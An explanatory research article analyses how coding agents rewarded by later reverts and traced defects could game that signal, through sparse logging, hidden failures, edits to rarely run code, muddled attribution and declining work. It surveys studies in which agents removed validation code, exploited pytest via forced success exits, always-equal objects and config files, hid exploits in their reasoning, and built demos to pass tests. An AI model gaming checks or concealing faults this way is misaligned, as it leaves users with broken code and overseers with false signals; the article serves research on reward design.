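# How coding agents could game rewards based on reverts and defects

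## How do reverts and defects become a reward for a coding agent?

A coding agent is a system built around a large language model that reads a codebase, edits files, runs commands and tests, and returns a finished change. Developers usually train such agents by scoring their work immediately, most often by running tests. They can instead wait and score what happens to the code after it joins a real project. The agent then loses reward if the project's team later undoes the change (a revert) or if somebody traces a bug back to it (a defect). Reverts and defects are attractive training signals because they come from real use, whereas a test suite covers only what its writer thought of. But the penalty applies only to faults that people find, trace and act on, so an agent can lower its penalty without writing better code.

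### What happens to a change

Suppose an agent is asked to add discount codes to an online shop's checkout. It edits four files and records the edits in the project's version history as a *commit*. It then opens a *pull request*, which proposes one or more commits for the project's maintainers to review. If the maintainers accept the pull request, they *merge* it, and the edits become part of the shared code. Many pull requests are never merged. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) estimated the probability of a merge at 84.3% for pull requests by Claude, 73.5% for Codex and 43% for Devin.

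Now suppose the merged change miscalculates tax whenever a customer combines two discounts. If someone on the team notices, the team will usually either *revert* the change, with a later commit that undoes it, or *fix forward*, repairing the fault with a new commit and leaving the rest of the change in place. Fixing forward leaves no revert to count, so a penalty based on reverts alone doesn't apply to the agent that wrote the bug. That agent may also write the fix. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) tracked later fixes to 6,774 merged agent pull requests, and most of the fixes it verified came from the same agent that had written the original change.

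A customer might instead complain about the fault two months later, and a developer might correct the tax calculation without knowing which change broke it. Counting the fault against the agent then requires *defect attribution*, which means tracing a bug to the commit that introduced it (the *bug-introducing commit*). The standard algorithm, SZZ, selects the commit that last changed the lines a fix removes or alters, which is sometimes the wrong commit.

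The fault may also go unnoticed, perhaps because nobody combines two discounts or because the customers who do never check the tax. The version history then looks exactly as it would if the change were sound. In *Bots for the last mile*, an announcement from the coding-tools company Cursor, Lalkaka says the most common reason a bad change goes unnoticed is a lack of instrumentation, the logs and metrics that would show the fault in operation. Cursor has a monitoring product to sell, and Lalkaka gives no figures to support the claim. It is still relevant because the agent often writes the logging too, and so partly controls the instrumentation.

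A training process can't wait indefinitely for reverts and defects to appear, so it has to count only those that surface within a fixed period after the merge, called the *observation window*.

### The reward and its parts

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, and a scoring procedure gives the attempt a number, the *reward*. The whole attempt, including every file the model reads and every command it runs, is called a *rollout*. An optimizer then adjusts the model's weights to make the choices in high-scoring rollouts more probable and those in low-scoring rollouts less probable. This changes the *policy*, the agent's learned tendency to act one way or another in a given situation. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes Cursor's own coding model, expresses the policy as the probability of the next action given the task and everything that has happened in the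 rollout so far. Because the whole rollout gets a single reward at the end, training also faces the problem of *credit assignment*, which is working out which of the many choices led to that reward.

Trainers ease that problem by repeating tasks. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of the infrastructure company Fireworks explained that a simulated task can run 16 or 128 times, so the trainer can compare good and bad attempts from the same starting point. With live users, the trainer gets only one rollout. A reward based on merged code would have the same limitation, since a project merges one version of a change and the trainer can't observe how the other versions would have turned out.

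The simplest version of such a reward gives credit for a merged change and subtracts a penalty for trouble inside the window:

$$R = M\,(1 - \lambda_V V - \lambda_D D)$$

Here $M$ is 1 if the maintainers merge the change and 0 if they don't. $V$ is 1 if the team reverts the change within the observation window and 0 otherwise, and $D$ is 1 if somebody traces a defect to it within the window and 0 otherwise. The weights $\lambda_V$ and $\lambda_D$ set the penalties for a revert and a traced defect. If both weights are 2, a merged change earns 1 if it has neither, −1 if it is only reverted, and −3 if it has both. This formula is an illustration and doesn't come from any published system.

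What matters for gaming is how the probability of each penalty breaks up. For a penalty to land, the change must contain a defect, somebody must find it in time, and somebody must then respond in the particular way that the reward counts:

$$P(\text{defect penalty}) = P(\text{defect}) \times P(\text{found within the window} \mid \text{defect}) \times P(\text{traced to this commit} \mid \text{found})$$

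$$P(\text{revert penalty}) = P(\text{defect}) \times P(\text{found within the window} \mid \text{defect}) \times P(\text{reverted, not fixed forward} \mid \text{found})$$

Only P(defect) measures the quality of the code. The chance of discovery depends on how often people run the code, how visibly it fails and how long the window is. The chance of tracing depends on the attribution method and on how the agent laid out its edits. Whether a team reverts or fixes forward depends on its habits and on how much other work it would lose by undoing the change. The way an agent writes code affects all of these, whether or not anyone intended it to.

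Suppose 200 of 1,000 merged changes contain a defect. People find half of those defects within the window and trace 60% of the ones they find, so 60 defective changes are penalized and 140 are not. If the agent learns to write better code and halves its defects to 100, penalties fall to 30 and 70 defective changes go unpenalized. If its code stays just as bad but its defects become half as likely to be found, penalties also fall to 30, but 170 defective changes go unpenalized. The reward improves by the same amount in both cases. A real training run could produce either behavior, depending on which one the policy happens to try and how consistently it raises the reward.

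Every factor in the formula is zero for work the agent never attempts. If the agent declines the checkout task, or delivers the discount field but leaves out the tax logic, the missing code cannot contain a defect. Doing nothing therefore earns 0, which is better than attempting the task whenever the expected penalty exceeds the credit for a merge. With a weight of 5 on traced defects and no other penalty, this happens when the agent's chance of being blamed for a defect is above one in five.

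The decomposition leaves out undeserved penalties. Teams also revert good changes, for instance because a launch date moved, and a defect can be attributed to a commit that didn't cause it. These cases add a term that doesn't depend on P(defect), so an agent that wrote flawless code would still gain from looking less blameworthy. The formula also rewards each merged change, which favors splitting one piece of work into five.

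### Specification gaming

A *proxy reward* is a measurable score that trainers use in place of what they really want. The designers of a revert-and-defect reward want code that works and keeps working, and $R$ is their proxy for it. *Specification gaming*, also called *reward hacking*, means scoring well on a proxy reward in ways its designers did not intend.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), a report by the Qwen Team, which develops the Qwen models, argues that every automatic check on a coding agent is a proxy for human intent, and that training widens the gap between the two. It treats reward hacking as a kind of false positive in which the agent exploits a weakness to pass a check without solving the task. Ordinary false positives come from gaps in the check alone. A merged change with an undiscovered defect is a false positive of the reward $R$, and it becomes gaming when training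 has led the agent to produce changes whose defects stay undiscovered.

An agent can game these rewards without intending to deceive. The optimizer raises the probability of whatever came before a high score. If fewer bugs are traced to changes with sparse logging, the policy will drift toward sparse logging, even if the model never represents the connection. A capable agent might also work out that reverts and defects count only within a certain time window, and plan around it. That would also be gaming, and more worrying, but the reward record would look much the same in both cases.

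Researchers have observed coding agents gaming other rewards in similar ways. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Code Repair* (2025), an agent trained for longer, to 3,000 steps, raised its pull-request success to 65% by removing validation code. The Qwen Team measured hacking on three variants of SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents try to resolve real GitHub issues. Adding a filter for badly specified tasks and a monitor on the agent's behavior cut the rate of tasks resolved by hacking from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the rate of clean solutions rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

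In the same report, the team also checked which suspect behaviors correlated with success on its training tasks, where the model resolved 59.99% of attempts overall. It succeeded in 72.34% of attempts in which it retrieved an existing solution, but in only 41.47% of those in which it tampered with the evaluation harness, in an environment the team had already hardened. The correlations are weak, and an agent may tamper more on tasks it is failing anyway, so the figures don't establish cause. Still, they are a reminder that training reinforces a shortcut only if it increases the reward. Nobody has published equivalent figures for a reward based on reverts and defects.

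### How close practice has come

Most coding agents are trained on rewards computed well before a merge. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends test execution as the main reward for resolving issues when tests are available, supplemented by other signals. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu et al., 2026) sorts 108 methods into seven classes by the evidence they learn from, and a method can belong to several. Execution outcomes appear in 99 methods, while human judgments, which include code review, acceptance and rejection, appear in 5. No class is dedicated to reverts or to defects traced after the fact.

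Training does use version history, but mainly as a source of reference solutions. SWE-RL, a method in both surveys, rewards an agent for writing a patch similar to the reference patch from the project's history. The Qwen Team builds test-based tasks from merged GitHub pull requests and removes all later commits from each repository because they might reveal the solution. This also removes any reverts or follow-up fixes that came after the pull request.

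The closest published practice is from Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents and trains a model for it called Composer. The main training takes place in simulated sessions and rewards correctness, succinctness and conformity to software engineering principles. Cursor has added a second stage that it calls real-time RL. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe this stage in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor serves a *checkpoint*, a saved version of the model, to its users, collects billions of tokens of their interactions, converts their responses into rewards and computes new weights. It then runs the updated model through its evaluation suites to catch regressions and deploys it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours, so users can encounter several new versions in a day.

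Cursor evaluated the method on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different users different versions and compares the outcomes. The measure "agent edit persists in codebase" rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency fell by 10.3%.

Persistence of edits, which resembles the absence of a revert, is the closest thing to a revert measure in any published account of training. But Jackson and colleagues don't define "persists" or give a time span for it, and they list it as a result of the A/B test without saying that it contributes to the reward. They do say that part of the reward comes from the edits the model makes, and they report two occasions on which Composer learned to game the loop. The timing also differs, since Composer's users typically respond within an hour of a suggested edit, while a defect in merged code can take weeks to surface.

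That gap may narrow. Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, told Sequoia Capital that the interval between updates, now a few hours, will have to lengthen as the model takes on longer tasks. He described the live signals only as signs that a user was "happy or sad" with a response, and did not disclose the reward in the main training recipe. In *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026), a talk published by AI Engineer, Cursor's Lee Robinson says that ratings, comments and A/B tests guide the company's choice of evaluations and training problems. In one kind of problem, Cursor deletes a feature from a working application and rewards the agent when all the tests pass again. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source code-completion system with a simpler live signal, in which the reward is the user's immediate acceptance or rejection of a suggestion.

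The Qwen Team also learns from users, but by a different method. Its June 2026 report describes records of 125,528 sessions in which senior engineers at the company used a coding assistant for their daily work. The sessions contain 535,737 rounds, each made up of one user message and the assistant's full response. A language model classified each user reply as a positive, negative or neutral verdict on the previous round. The report's example of an explicit rejection is "no, revert it". Excluding opening rounds, which have no previous round to judge, 76.6% of the verdicts were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive.

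A "no, revert it" in a chat differs from a revert in a project's history because it comes from the person who asked for the work, minutes after seeing it, and often before any merge. The team also used the verdicts for fine-tuning and for a form of preference training that pushes the model toward well-received behavior and away from badly received behavior, rather than as a reinforcement-learning reward. The preference training raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified to 59.8%, from 54.2% with ordinary fine-tuning, so delayed human reactions of this kind can carry useful information.

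The Qwen method and the reward $R$ treat silence differently. In the Qwen Team's preference training, the large majority of rounds are neutral and count as neither approval nor rejection, though the model still learns to imitate them as it would in ordinary fine-tuning. Under $R$, a merged change that nobody complains about earns full credit, as though silence proved its quality. Most of the ways an agent could game such a reward involve making complaints less likely.

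Data for a reward based on reverts and defects is getting easier to collect. Cursor's Rollouts product, which Lalkaka announced in September 2026, follows a change from pull request to production, compares the system's behavior before and after deployment, and identifies the suspected change when something gets worse. Depending on the customer's settings, it can also open a pull request to revert that change, for a human to approve. This produces something close to a record of which changes caused which problems, though the announcement doesn't mention using it for training. Cursor has separately reported that the training of Grok 4.5, a model it built jointly with SpaceXAI, included trillions of tokens of Cursor data on how users interact with codebases, but the description doesn't mention reverts as a reward. *Self-Optimizing Agentic Systems*, a proposal on a personal website, does suggest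 a similar reinforcement-learning reward, based on whether merged code survives and how it is later rewritten.

Limited searches of the published literature up to early December 2026 found no training run with a stated reward based on reverts or traced defects. A private run could well exist, both because the searches were limited and because companies such as Cursor keep secret how they compute rewards. For now, claims about how an agent would behave under this reward have to rest on gaming observed under other rewards, records of what happens to merged code, or reasoning from the incentives.

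## Can a signal that arrives weeks late teach an agent to evade it?

A reward based on reverts and defects would probably teach an agent too little for it to learn elaborate evasion schemes. Penalties are infrequent and late, and some have nothing to do with how the agent wrote the code. An agent could much more plausibly learn evasion through ordinary coding habits, such as how much logging it writes.

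### The case for doubt

Suppose a team reverts 11.5% of an agent's merged pull requests (the records behind rates of this size come later), and some habit would cut that to 10.5%. To tell the two rates apart, someone would need this many pull requests in each group, with the habit and without it:

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

At the conventional 5% significance level and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real), the two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84, which gives

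$$n \approx \frac{7.85 \times 0.196}{0.01^2} \approx 15{,}400$$

So the comparison takes about 15,000 pull requests per group. An agent with 1,000 merged changes a day would need a month to produce both groups, and the last changes would need a full observation window before anyone could count them. Larger effects require far fewer pull requests. A habit that halved the revert rate would be detectable with about 370 per group.

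The formula assumes that the groups differ only in the habit and that each revert is an independent event. Neither is likely. An agent may write sparse logging mostly in small utility scripts, which teams seldom revert anyway, and one bad release can lead a team to revert ten pull requests at once. Because a project merges only one version of each change, the trainer also has to estimate how much trouble a typical attempt at that task would have caused, and errors in that estimate add more noise to the signal.

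The delay also makes the training data old. Reinforcement learning works best on the current model's own attempts, but at Cursor's pace of one model update about every five hours, a 30-day window would close about 144 updates after the agent wrote the change. The standard correction for older attempts is to weight each one by its probability under the new model divided by its probability under the old model. For long rollouts, this ratio becomes very large or very small. If the new model is 1% less likely to make each of 1,000 small choices, the rollout's weight falls to about 0.00004. Trainers can cap these ratios, but that makes the correction inaccurate.

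An agent also has to stumble on an evasion before training can reinforce it. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on a puzzle game where the right answer is known exactly. When the right action was rare, each run learned it either everywhere or not at all. The expected number of groups of attempts in which the rare action wins, which is available before training, predicted the outcome. About 35 such groups gave even odds of learning it. A reward on merged code has no groups of attempts, so that number doesn't transfer, but the principle should. If the agent never happens to write a defect that stays dormant until day 31, training can't reinforce writing one.

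A coding agent would gain little reward even if it evaded a revert penalty perfectly. Because 88.5% of changes avoid the penalty anyway, preventing every revert would raise the average reward by only 0.115 times the penalty weight, or 0.23 per merged change with the weight of 2 used earlier. By contrast, when an agent exploits a flawed test on a task it can't solve, its reward goes from zero to the maximum.

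Some models are slow to learn hacking even when the reward is immediate. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a test environment with about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit. The researchers tried many variations of reinforcement learning on Qwen 3 models, mainly the 8B and 14B versions. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. In one run, the measure of hacking rose about five times more slowly than the reward. Many of the "hacks" in that run were honest but buggy solutions that passed because the tests covered too little. They earned reward without any trick, much like a merged bug that goes unnoticed.

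### How a weak signal still shapes habits

The figure of 15,000 matters to a person deciding whether a habit makes a difference, but an optimizer updates the model after each batch without making that decision. It moves the model in whatever direction the batch favors, and its mistakes partly cancel over many batches. With the same two revert rates and a habit that appears in half of all changes, the changes with the habit will have the lower revert rate in about 56% of batches of 100 merged changes, 69% of batches of 1,000, and 94% of batches of 10,000. The average update favors the habit at every batch size, even if the agent doesn't know what a revert is.

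Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, work out the mathematics of this process. Let $s$ be 1 for a change that shows the habit and 0 for one that doesn't, let $T$ be the share of changes that show it, and let $\omega$ be the factor by which an update multiplies the probability of a particular change. For a trait that can be read off the output itself, one update alters its frequency by

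$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

This is the selection term of the Price equation, which evolutionary biologists use to describe how a trait's average changes between generations. For a yes-or-no habit it reduces to $T(1-T)(\bar\omega_1 - \bar\omega_0)$, where the two averages cover changes with and without the habit. Suppose 20% of changes have sparse logging, and an update multiplies their probability by 1.04 on average and the probability of all other changes by 0.99. Sparse logging then rises to 20.8%. If each update multiplied the odds of sparse logging by 1.05, 50 updates would raise it from 20% to about 74%.

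The equation holds whether or not the habit causes the higher reward. Soubki and colleagues tested this by giving a small Qwen model multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each with a suggested answer from a user. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. Training lasted 100 updates, each using 16 questions with eight answers per question. The accuracy of the suggestions varied between runs from 10% to 90%. Where suggestions were right at least half the time, the trained model followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate evaluation. This shows that training can strengthen a habit that the reward doesn't directly score. The experiment provides little evidence about how fast a habit would spread under delayed penalties, because its reward was immediate and exact.

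A behavior's prevalence before training matters as much as the reward it earns. Soubki and colleagues varied how common a trait was at the start in a simulated policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions each, and a trait that no action displayed could neither rise nor fall. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies a similar rule to a production-style model: the change in a behavior per batch is proportional to its prevalence before reinforcement learning times its average advantage under the reward. A version of the rule for the reward itself, with its constant fitted on a single run, predicted the gains in each reward component across 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79. Coding agents already produce sparse logging, broad exception handlers and large mixed commits, so training can select for these ordinary habits as well as for more exotic evasions.

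The delay itself need not do much damage to credit assignment. If the trainer stores each rollout with an identifier, it can match the reward to the rollout after five weeks as well as after five minutes. The optimizer then makes all the choices in that rollout more likely, or all of them less likely. If a change escapes penalty, its careful check for missing values becomes more likely, and so do its sparse logging and its variable names. Over many changes, the effects on variable names average out, while choices associated with fewer penalties become more likely. These can include both the check, which prevents defects, and the sparse logging, which hides them.

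During a long wait, other developers edit the same files, traffic shifts and launch dates move, so the outcome depends less and less on what the agent did. The wait also slows training. A trainer who waited 30 days for the result of each update would get 12 rounds a year, compared with about 1,750 on a five-hour cycle. With overlapping windows, the trainer could update daily from month-old outcomes, but would still have to wait a month to see how any one update affected penalties.

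Agents seem to hack much more when they get more rounds of feedback. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* studied agents that repeatedly revised code against a public set of evaluations, while the researchers kept a separate set of real tasks. On Kernel-Bench, a benchmark for optimizing GPU code, 73.8% of optimizations improved the public score with no gain on the real tasks. On the algorithm benchmark ALE-Bench, the figure was 46.8%. The share of hacking rose from 26.4% at 10 steps to 57.8% at 100. These agents revised their code without having their weights retrained, but the result supports one part of the sceptical case, that an agent with a dozen rounds of feedback has had less opportunity to drift toward hacking than one with a thousand.

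Late penalties can still affect training after the model has been replaced, because the records outlast the model. A developer could train its successor on the merged changes that drew no penalty during their windows. In the earlier example, 200 of 1,000 merged changes contain defects, and people find 100 of those defects and trace 60. Suppose half the changes have full logging and half have sparse logging, with defects equally common in both halves, and that people find 80% of the defects in well-logged code but only 20% in the rest. Then 48 of the 500 well-logged changes draw a penalty, against 12 of the 500 sparsely logged ones. Among the changes that survive, 51.9% have sparse logging. One round of filtering raises that share by only about two percentage points, so simple filtering would teach evasion slowly, but it would favor sparse logging in every generation.

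A noisy reward can also change a model in ways unrelated to what the reward measures. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained checkpoints of OLMo 2, an open 7-billion-parameter model, with random rewards. Two checkpoints trained on the same rollouts and rewards responded differently, which the paper attributes partly to the starting model. If an agent trained on reverts began to log less, that alone wouldn't prove it had learned to do so because logging less reduced its penalties. To test that, the trainer would need a comparison run with the revert labels shuffled.

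### What coding agents have learned from faster rewards

Cursor's two incidents with Composer are the closest observed cases of an agent gaming a live reward. Laboratory studies use even faster and cleaner rewards, and their training effects are correspondingly strong.

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on 1,461 hard programming problems for 500 steps. They scored submissions with pytest, a Python testing tool, set up so that a submission could interfere with its own grading. It could end the test process with a success code before any failure registered, return an object that compares as equal to anything, or add a configuration file that turns failures into passes. The models earned reward for passing this evaluator. The researchers audited the results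 with a strict evaluator that blocks all three exploits, but it did not affect the reward.

In one setting, the system prompt described the exploits. The leaky pass rate rose in all four models while the strict pass rate stayed near zero, and instructions not to hack delayed and reduced the behavior but didn't prevent it. In the other setting, the models had learned about the testing environment from synthetic documents before reinforcement learning, and the prompt didn't mention hacking. All four models again learned to hack, though the exploit used most differed between them. The two Qwen models hid or disguised the exploit in their reasoning in about 30% of confirmed hacks, and Llama and Gemma did so in nearly 100%, even though nothing in the reward favored concealment.

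The exploits and both ways of supplying knowledge came from Anthropic's study of reward hacking in production coding environments, which MacDiarmid and colleagues published in November 2025. Hu and colleagues summarize that study as showing that reinforcement learning can elicit hacking from what a model already knows about how its code will be run and tested. The same could plausibly happen with reverts, since public documentation explains how teams revert changes and how tools trace bugs to commits, and a model is likely to know this before reinforcement learning starts. But it wouldn't learn to evade reverts as quickly. The exploits in the study worked every time, earned reward immediately and turned failure into success, whereas an agent that hides a defect only gets the result that most changes already get, which is no penalty.

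The prior knowledge probably explains part of why EleutherAI's results were different. EleutherAI put hints in its problem descriptions but did not first train the models on documents about the exploits. It also found large differences between model families. After fine-tuning on 13 kinds of exploit, GPT-OSS 20B used exploits from 13 new kinds in about 25% of cases without being asked to, while Qwen 3 32B did so in under 5%. Results from one model therefore don't reliably predict how another will behave, whether rewards are fast or slow.

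Agents can also pick up habits from each other without training. Hu and colleagues showed clean agents ten passing submissions, taken from other tasks, by a Qwen model that had learned the configuration-file exploit. Claude Opus 4.7 then submitted confirmed hacks 84.9% of the time, and GPT-5.5 did so 0.4% of the time. In a shared codebase, agents constantly read code that earlier agents merged. Sparse logging is easier to mistake for house style than the configuration-file exploit is. A replacement model might therefore copy it from the code before any penalty reached its own training, though nobody has tested this.

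An agent may also narrow its work to fit a check within a single task. Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), in *Building to the Test*, asked two production agents running on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 to rebuild a data table from one web framework in another and deliver it as a reusable library. A hidden suite of 222 tests checked the behavior of a demo application that was supposed to use the library. In six of the 18 runs, the agents couldn't run the tests, and they delivered real but incomplete libraries that scored between 148 and 189. In the other 12, they could run the tests and see which ones failed, but they couldn't see the test code. Eleven of those 12 runs scored 221 or 222, but in seven of the 12 the agent had put at least some of the tested behavior directly into the demo and left that part of the library unused or missing.

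The researchers confirmed this by disabling parts of the libraries. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests still passed after they disabled the library's column-resizing code. The same edit broke 12 of the 29 tests in a Claude run whose demo did use the library. Even the Claude runs that kept their libraries intact dropped unscored work. All three Claude runs without the tests included a package manifest and the agent's own unit tests, but none of the six runs with the tests did.

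This experiment involved no training, so it shows what existing agents do when they have a checker at hand. One GPT-5.5 run had access to the tests but never ran them, and it produced a genuine library that scored 161. Ma and colleagues conclude that using the checker, not just having access to it, triggers the behavior. An agent has no such checker for reverts. It can't test whether maintainers will undo a change next month, so it can't fit its work to that outcome by trial and error. It can still neglect whatever it guesses no one will penalize.

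### Selected habits and deliberate evasion

The evasion described so far doesn't require the agent to know what it is avoiding. Deliberate evasion requires the agent to represent the penalty and act on its beliefs about it. For example, it might choose a storage format that will overflow in the sixth week because it thinks reverts count for only 30 days. If the developers extended the window to 90 days and the agent learned of this, a deliberate evader could adapt in its next task, while an agent with only a habit selected by training would keep that habit until new penalties trained it away.

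In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behavior depends on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. They distinguish it from behavior that earns reward without such reasoning. To measure it, they fine-tuned two copies of the same model on synthetic documents describing opposite preferences. In one copy's documents, the grader wants one thing and another authority, such as users or the developer's leadership, wants the reverse. The other copy's documents swap these preferences. A model is more reward-seeking if its copies' behavior follows the grader more closely.

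The researchers applied this to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. In one coding task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, and breaking the promise was the way to finish the task. A late checkpoint broke it 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewarded task completion, and 9% after reading that the grader rewarded honesty. The figures for an early checkpoint were 40% and 24%. In 14 coding evaluations that measured neutral style choices, such as single or double quotes, the model also leaned more toward the grader's preference as training went on, while how it leaned between other authorities changed comparatively little.

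The models formed their beliefs about the grader from documents, without needing a reward first. This matters for a delayed penalty because a strongly reward-seeking agent that learned from a blog post or an internal file that reverts reduce its reward might start avoiding them at once. The noise calculation would then be irrelevant. Fast rewards could make an agent reward-seeking, and late penalties could merely give it something new to avoid. Højmark and colleagues found that two models trained to hack their rewards had become more sensitive to grader preferences on one of the style choices. The average shift toward the grader's preference was 86 percentage points in the hacking version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 in the original. For Kimi K2.5, the shifts were 15 and 2 points.

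Pleasing a grader by breaking a promise takes one action, though, while evading a revert requires predicting what maintainers will notice weeks later. The tests don't measure whether a model can do that well. The disposition also isn't universal. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and the effect did not replicate.

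Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and verifies it empirically across different training pipelines and models. *Physics of RL* suggests that variety in training may be one pressure that favors deliberate evasion. In its toy mathematical model, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, and with enough variety it dominates even when it starts out very rare. Merged code is varied because it comes from thousands of projects with different languages, tests and customs. A particular trick for confusing bug attribution might work in a few of them, while a general policy of avoiding blame would work in nearly all. Training on merged code could therefore make deliberate evasion more likely,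 although this argument extrapolates from a toy model.

### A predictor in place of the wait

A trainer who doesn't want to wait for reverts can train a second model to predict them. This predictor learns from past changes and their outcomes, then estimates the probability that each new change will be penalized. The trainer can use that estimate to set the reward immediately. The argument about the predictor's effects is based only on reasoning about incentives, without experimental evidence.

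The predictor would remove most of the obstacles in the sceptical case. The trainer could run the current model on each task 16 times, score the attempts and compare them. Each score would also be a probability, which carries far more information than a yes or no. In the logging example, penalties fall on 9.6% of the well-logged changes and 2.4% of the sparsely logged ones. Detecting that difference from raw outcomes takes about 170 changes per group, but an accurate predictor could show it in a single pair of attempts.

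But both halves of that example contain the same number of defects. The predictor would give sparsely logged code a better score because people find fewer of its defects, and that score would correctly predict the penalties. Its training data label an undiscovered defect as a success, so more data of the same kind would only make its predictions more confident. The predictor would also make errors of its own, especially on code unlike anything in the records, and an agent that tried many versions of a change would tend to find the ones the predictor overrated.

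Developers might also let the agent consult the predictor while it works, to identify risky edits. The agent could then check each edit immediately, which it can't do with reverts. It could remove log lines one at a time and keep each deletion that lowered the predicted risk.

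## Why do defects in rarely executed code go unpunished?

Much faulty code never fails during the observation window, because nobody runs it under the conditions that trigger the fault. A piece of code's *exposure* is how often people run, test or inspect it, and in what variety of conditions. *Exposure bias* is the error of assuming code is sound because little has happened that could reveal its faults. The reward $R$ has this bias because it gives full credit to a faulty change that hardly anyone has used.

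### The same fault in two places

Suppose an agent writes a fault that makes the code fail once in every 10,000 runs. If the runs are independent, the probability of at least one failure in $n$ runs is

$$P(\text{at least one failure}) = 1 - (1 - q)^n$$

where $q$ is the probability of failure on a single run, here 0.0001. Customers run the shop's checkout 1,000 times a day, so a 90-day window contains 90,000 runs and the fault shows with probability 99.99%. If the same fault sits in a report that one accountant runs once a day, the window contains 90 runs and the probability is 0.9%. Assume that the team traces every failure to the right commit and that the penalty weight is 2. The agent can then expect to lose 2.0 for the fault in the checkout and 0.018 for the fault in the report. The code is equally bad, but the expected penalty differs about 110-fold.

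Waiting longer doesn't help much. After a year of daily runs, the probability that the fault has appeared is still only 3.6%, and it takes about 19 years to reach 50%.

Even a weak, delayed signal could be enough to detect a gap this wide. If 20% of changes contain such a fault and people trace 60% of the faults they find, penalties fall on 12% of changes to the frequently executed code and about 0.1% of changes to the rarely executed code. Telling those rates apart takes about 60 merged changes per group, compared with about 15,000 in the earlier revert example. Real faults vary a lot in how easily they are triggered, so the real gap would be narrower.

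How often code runs is a poor guide to how much harm a failure does. There is a reasonable case for penalizing rare failures less, since a fault that nobody encounters harms nobody, and a team with limited time should usually worry more about the checkout than about the report. But suppose the agent breaks the script that restores the shop's database from a backup, so that it fails every time, and the shop needs the script once every three years on average. The chance that anyone needs it within 90 days is about 8%, so the agent escapes the penalty 92% of the time. When the team does need the script, the shop could lose all its orders.

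A security flaw can also go unnoticed because ordinary customers may never send the input that triggers it, but an attacker who discovers that input can send it at will. Code can also run for the first time after the window for counting defects has closed, as it would if an agent wrote the code for a year-end tax report in February.

The calculations so far assume that somebody notices every failure. Let $v$ be the probability that somebody notices a given failure, $r$ the number of runs per day and $W$ the length of the window in days. Then

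$$P(\text{found within the window}) = 1 - (1 - qv)^{rW} \approx 1 - e^{-qvrW}$$

For a fixed window, this depends only on the product of $q$, $v$ and $r$. An agent can therefore lower its penalty by editing code that people seldom run, by leaving faults that seldom trigger, or by making failures harder to notice. A hundredfold cut in any of the three factors has the same effect on the reward. The checkout fault causes nine failures in 90 days on average. If people notice only one failure in 100, the probability of discovering the fault drops from 99.99% to 8.6%.

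For users, though, there are at least fewer failures when faults are rarer or in code that runs less often, while hiding failures leaves all nine in place and delays the repair.

### What usage data show

The formula treats every run as a new chance for the fault to appear, so it overstates the exposure of code that does the same thing every time. For example, a job that processes one unchanging file 1,000 times a night tests only one case.

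Usage data from a mobile app suggest that new users expose more defects than repeated use by the same people. In *Modeling Relationship between Post-Release Faults and Usage in Mobile Software*, Dey and Mockus analyzed crashes in 169 releases of Avaya's Android communications app. Crashes rose in proportion to the number of new users raised to the power 1.3. The researchers found no direct link between crashes and how long or how often each person used the app.

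In a follow-up paper, *Deriving a Usage-Independent Software Quality Metric*, Dey and Mockus (2020) put the exponent at 1.02 to 1.04 for the Android app and 1.6 for an iOS app. At those exponents, ten times as many new users would come with roughly 10 to 40 times as many crashes. They also found that among 520 packages on NPM, a public library of JavaScript code, those with more downloads had more reported issues, even after adjusting for the complexity of the code.

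Dey and Mockus warn that companies that ignore usage when they measure quality may reward the developers of products that few people use. They were writing about human developers, but $R$ would reward an agent in the same way.

The Shape of Code's *Call graph neighbourhood and fault prediction* (2026), a post on a software-engineering blog, makes the general point that users report faults in the code they execute. The size of the effect depends on what one counts. An earlier post on the same blog fitted a curve to 14,565 programs in a release of Debian, a version of Linux, and found that fault reports grew only as the number of installations to the power 0.3. On that curve, a program with ten times as many installations has about twice as many reports, and one with a thousand times as many installations has about eight times as many reports.

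The difference probably arises because crash counts include every failure, while fault reports mostly list distinct faults. Once users of a popular program have reported its obvious faults, further users mostly run into the same ones. The defect penalty in $R$ also applies once per faulty change, regardless of how many people the fault affects, so it may follow the shallower Debian curve more closely than the crash curves. Installation is also a rough measure of use, since people install many programs they rarely run. A reward designer can expect frequently executed code to incur more penalties, but can't assume the 110-fold figure is typical.

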